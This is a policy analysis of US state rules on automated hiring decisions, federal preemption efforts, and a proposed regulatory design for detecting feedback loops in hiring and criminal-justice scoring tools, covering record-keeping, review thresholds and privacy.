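Four states have recent rules on automated hiring decisions, and all of them emphasise telling people about the tools.

| State | Start date | Main duties of employers | Role of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 1 January 2026 | Give notice, and avoid AI that has a discriminatory effect | No audit required |
| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | Give notice, explain rejections and offer human review where reasonable | Legislature removed yearly impact assessments in 2026 |
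| California (privacy rules) | 1 January 2027 | Give notice, explain decisions and offer an opt-out or appeal, with exceptions | Courts may consider it under separate civil rights rules |
| Connecticut | 1 October 2027 | Give detailed written notice | Courts may consider it |

Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, report that Illinois also bans using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. The state has postponed its rules on how to give notice. Connecticut modelled its law partly on New York City's but left out the bias audit. Connecticut employers cannot defend against a discrimination claim by arguing that software made the choice.

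Colorado came closest to requiring regular reviews. Its 2024 law would have imposed a duty of reasonable care and required yearly impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Elon Musk's xAI sued, and a federal court paused enforcement in April 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports. In May the state replaced the law before it took effect. Companies no longer have to have a risk management policy or tell the attorney general about foreseeable risks of discrimination, according to Mondaq.

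The Justice Department had supported xAI's case, arguing that making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. A duty to count applicants and keep old versions of a model would be less vulnerable to that argument than a duty to remove every disparity, because counting and record-keeping don't require an employer to change anyone's result on account of race.

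The new Colorado law lets rejected applicants correct inaccurate personal data, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they can't correct opinions, predictions or scores. The right to correct data therefore doesn't cover most feature loops. For example, an employment gap caused by earlier rejections is accurate, so the applicant can't have it corrected.

Colorado and California also exempt some tools when a person is involved in the decision, though to different extents. California's privacy rules apply only when software makes a significant decision without human involvement. A recruiter counts as involved if they can interpret the output, consider it with other relevant information and change the decision. Colorado's rules also cover tools that guide or assist decisions, if the output materially influences the result. Byte Back (2026) describes two draft tests for showing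 that a person exercised independent judgement, and suggests that today's hiring processes could satisfy the second more easily.

These tests don't match how feedback works. In the European hiring experiment, professionals followed the software only slightly more often than chance, yet the biased version still changed which sex they favoured. An employer whose recruiters behaved like that might fall outside both states' rules even though its tool still affected later applicants and data.

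Colorado makes vendors and employers answer for their own conduct. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the law voids contract terms that would make someone else pay for a party's own discriminatory use of these tools. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026), vendors must give employers documentation. According to Ogletree Deakins, the attorney general has asked whether this documentation should include the vendor's tests and results. Including them would help a reviewer, particularly if vendors had to report on each version separately.

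Zweifel-Keegan does not list bail, sentencing or parole among the areas that the Colorado and California rules cover. Courts and prisons need their own rules, such as California's SB 36, which sets a timetable for validating pretrial tools.

### Federal limits on state law, and rules for government agencies

Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules by the end of November 2026. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that neither the order nor the proposed statement is a statute. EPIC, the privacy group in the title, argues that the president and the commission have no power to override state law.

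An early House draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including outside audits. It would not affect states' rules for organisations that use AI or states' own purchasing. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed a version that would also preserve stronger state laws.

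A state that wanted feedback reviews would therefore be safer placing the main duty on employers and courts. It could still influence vendors indirectly, for example by allowing its courts to buy only tools whose vendors keep old versions and announce changes.

In April 2025 the White House budget office told executive agencies, which include the Bureau of Prisons, to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it afterwards, and stop using it if it did not meet minimum standards. These instructions do not apply to courts or private employers. The First Step Act's yearly review of PATTERN is more specific, and Congress could add a sentence to that law requiring the Justice Department to test whether time credits change reoffending.

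Canada's directive on automated decisions also applies to federal agencies. In 2021, it required agencies to assess a system's likely effects before using it and required a human to make the final decision in high-risk cases. In *Ewert*, prison staff already made the decisions and could consult the disputed scores, so requiring a human decision would not have solved the problem. The directive's requirement to monitor systems for unintended outcomes is more useful, but an agency could monitor complaints and processing times without checking whether its past decisions had altered its records.

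### What a rule aimed at feedback would contain

Most of the parts already exist somewhere, though no law discussed here combines them.

| Part of the rule | Nearest existing law | What it would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Colorado covers tools that make, guide or assist decisions | Cover scores even if a person considers other factors |
| Baseline | None in the hiring laws | Totals for at least a year before first use |
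| Case records | EU logs, kept for six months | Scores and decisions for everyone, including people rejected or detained |
| Version log | EU vendors describe planned changes in the instructions | Dates of every version, cut-off and policy change, and copies of old models |
| Comparison over time | New York City requires applicant counts | The same organisation's figures, side by side for several years |
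| Pooled data | New York City lets auditors combine employers | Separate figures for each employer as well as the total |
| Reviewer | EU overseers need competence and authority | Someone who examines totals and can suspend the tool |
| Response | EU users must suspend a dangerous system | A deadline to correct a fault, justify it or stop |

The retention period for records should depend on how long it takes to observe outcomes. If an employer compares three yearly groups of applicants and needs a year to judge each group's work, its oldest records will be four years old when the comparison is complete. A court that makes the same comparison but follows defendants for two years needs to keep records for five years. Colorado requires employers to keep records of compliance for three years, according to Workforce Bulletin, but proof that an employer sent its notices would not show whom it rejected.

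The rule should also require some evidence about people the tool turned away. A court system could compare strict and lenient judges, and a large employcould offer a few rejected applicants trial places. The law should make the organisation say which missing outcomes it tried to estimate, how, and what it still doesn't know. It shouldn't prescribe one method, because some counties have too few judges to compare and some companies have no vacancies.

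A modest penalty for private employers that fail to keep records or carry out the review would be easier to enforce than liability for the discrimination itself, because a regulator can check whether a log exists without proving that anyone was harmed. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply to the results. The penalty is also fairer than Ajunwa's proposal to treat the failure as evidence of intent. Fining a court would only move public money around, so a court's permission to use the tool should lapse instead.

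Fear of lawsuits could still discourage honest reviews. Lawmakers could waive regulatory penalties for a fault that an organisation finds through its own review, provided that it reports the fault, suspends the tool where necessary, and corrects the fault within a fixed period. This protection should not stop harmed applicants from suing. If the law required the review, an organisation would also find it harder to claim, as Workday did about its bias tests, that the work was only for legal advice.

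### Small employers, privacy and box-ticking

Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, reasonably objects that Colorado published no estimate of what its rules would cost businesses. The rules start on 1 January 2027, and companies would see the final text only shortly before. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw notes that this promise does not bind future decisions. He asks for at least twelve months to comply, or for staged deadlines that start with the most important duties, such as human review.

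Staged deadlines make sense for a feedback rule, and the first should cover record-keeping. An employer can analyse the first year's applicants in the third year, but only if it has kept their applications. Keeping a dated table of applicants and selections costs little, so this duty could begin at once and the statistical work could follow a year or two later.

Exempting small companies is difficult because revenue is a poor guide to how many people a tool affects. A small firm that advertises one remote job can reject thousands of applicants. California's privacy rules cover companies that have annual revenue above about $28 million, hold large amounts of personal data, or earn a lot from selling it. Colorado has no size limit and includes non-profit organisations. The number of people scored each year would be a better threshold than revenue. Employers below it could just keep the log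 and send totals to the vendor, which would look for patterns across its customers.

A fixed percentage threshold would make small employers carry out many needless investigations. Suppose a law requires an investigation whenever the number of female applicants falls 30% or more below its usual level. An employer that averages 20 such applicants a year would see 14 or fewer in about one year in ten by chance alone, while one that averages 200 would almost never see 140 or fewer. Using pooled figures would produce fewer false alarms.

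Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping records for four or five years. A database of rejected applicants' ethnicity would be valuable to a thief, and Britain's data protection regulator has criticised hiring companies for keeping personal data indefinitely. But the reviewer doesn't need most of an application. The employer could delete the résumé and keep the score, system version, decision and outcome under a code, with sensitive data in a separate file. Once it knew the outcome, it could replace the individual records with totals.

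Employers in the EU could pool such totals even though they are not allowed to share the sensitive data behind them. They would have to combine very small groups so that nobody could be identified. This can hide the groups that are least understood, so the report should state which groups were combined.

Box-ticking may be the hardest problem to prevent. An employer can write "no feedback found" every year after a review that had no chance of finding any. The law could require each report to state the smallest difference that the review had an 80% chance of detecting. If 50 men and 50 women apply and 40% of the men pass, the review has that chance only if the women's pass rate is about 16% or lower. A reader of the report would then know that the employer could easily have missed a women's pass rate of 25%.

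A regulator should also choose some reports at random, ask for the records behind them and repeat the calculations. It should check that the employer included everyone it scored, and ask what the reviewer did about the largest change from the previous year. These checks would require staff and money that New York City did not provide when it passed Local Law 144. A legislature that can't fund them for every employer could begin with courts, prisons and the largest vendors, where one review covers many people.
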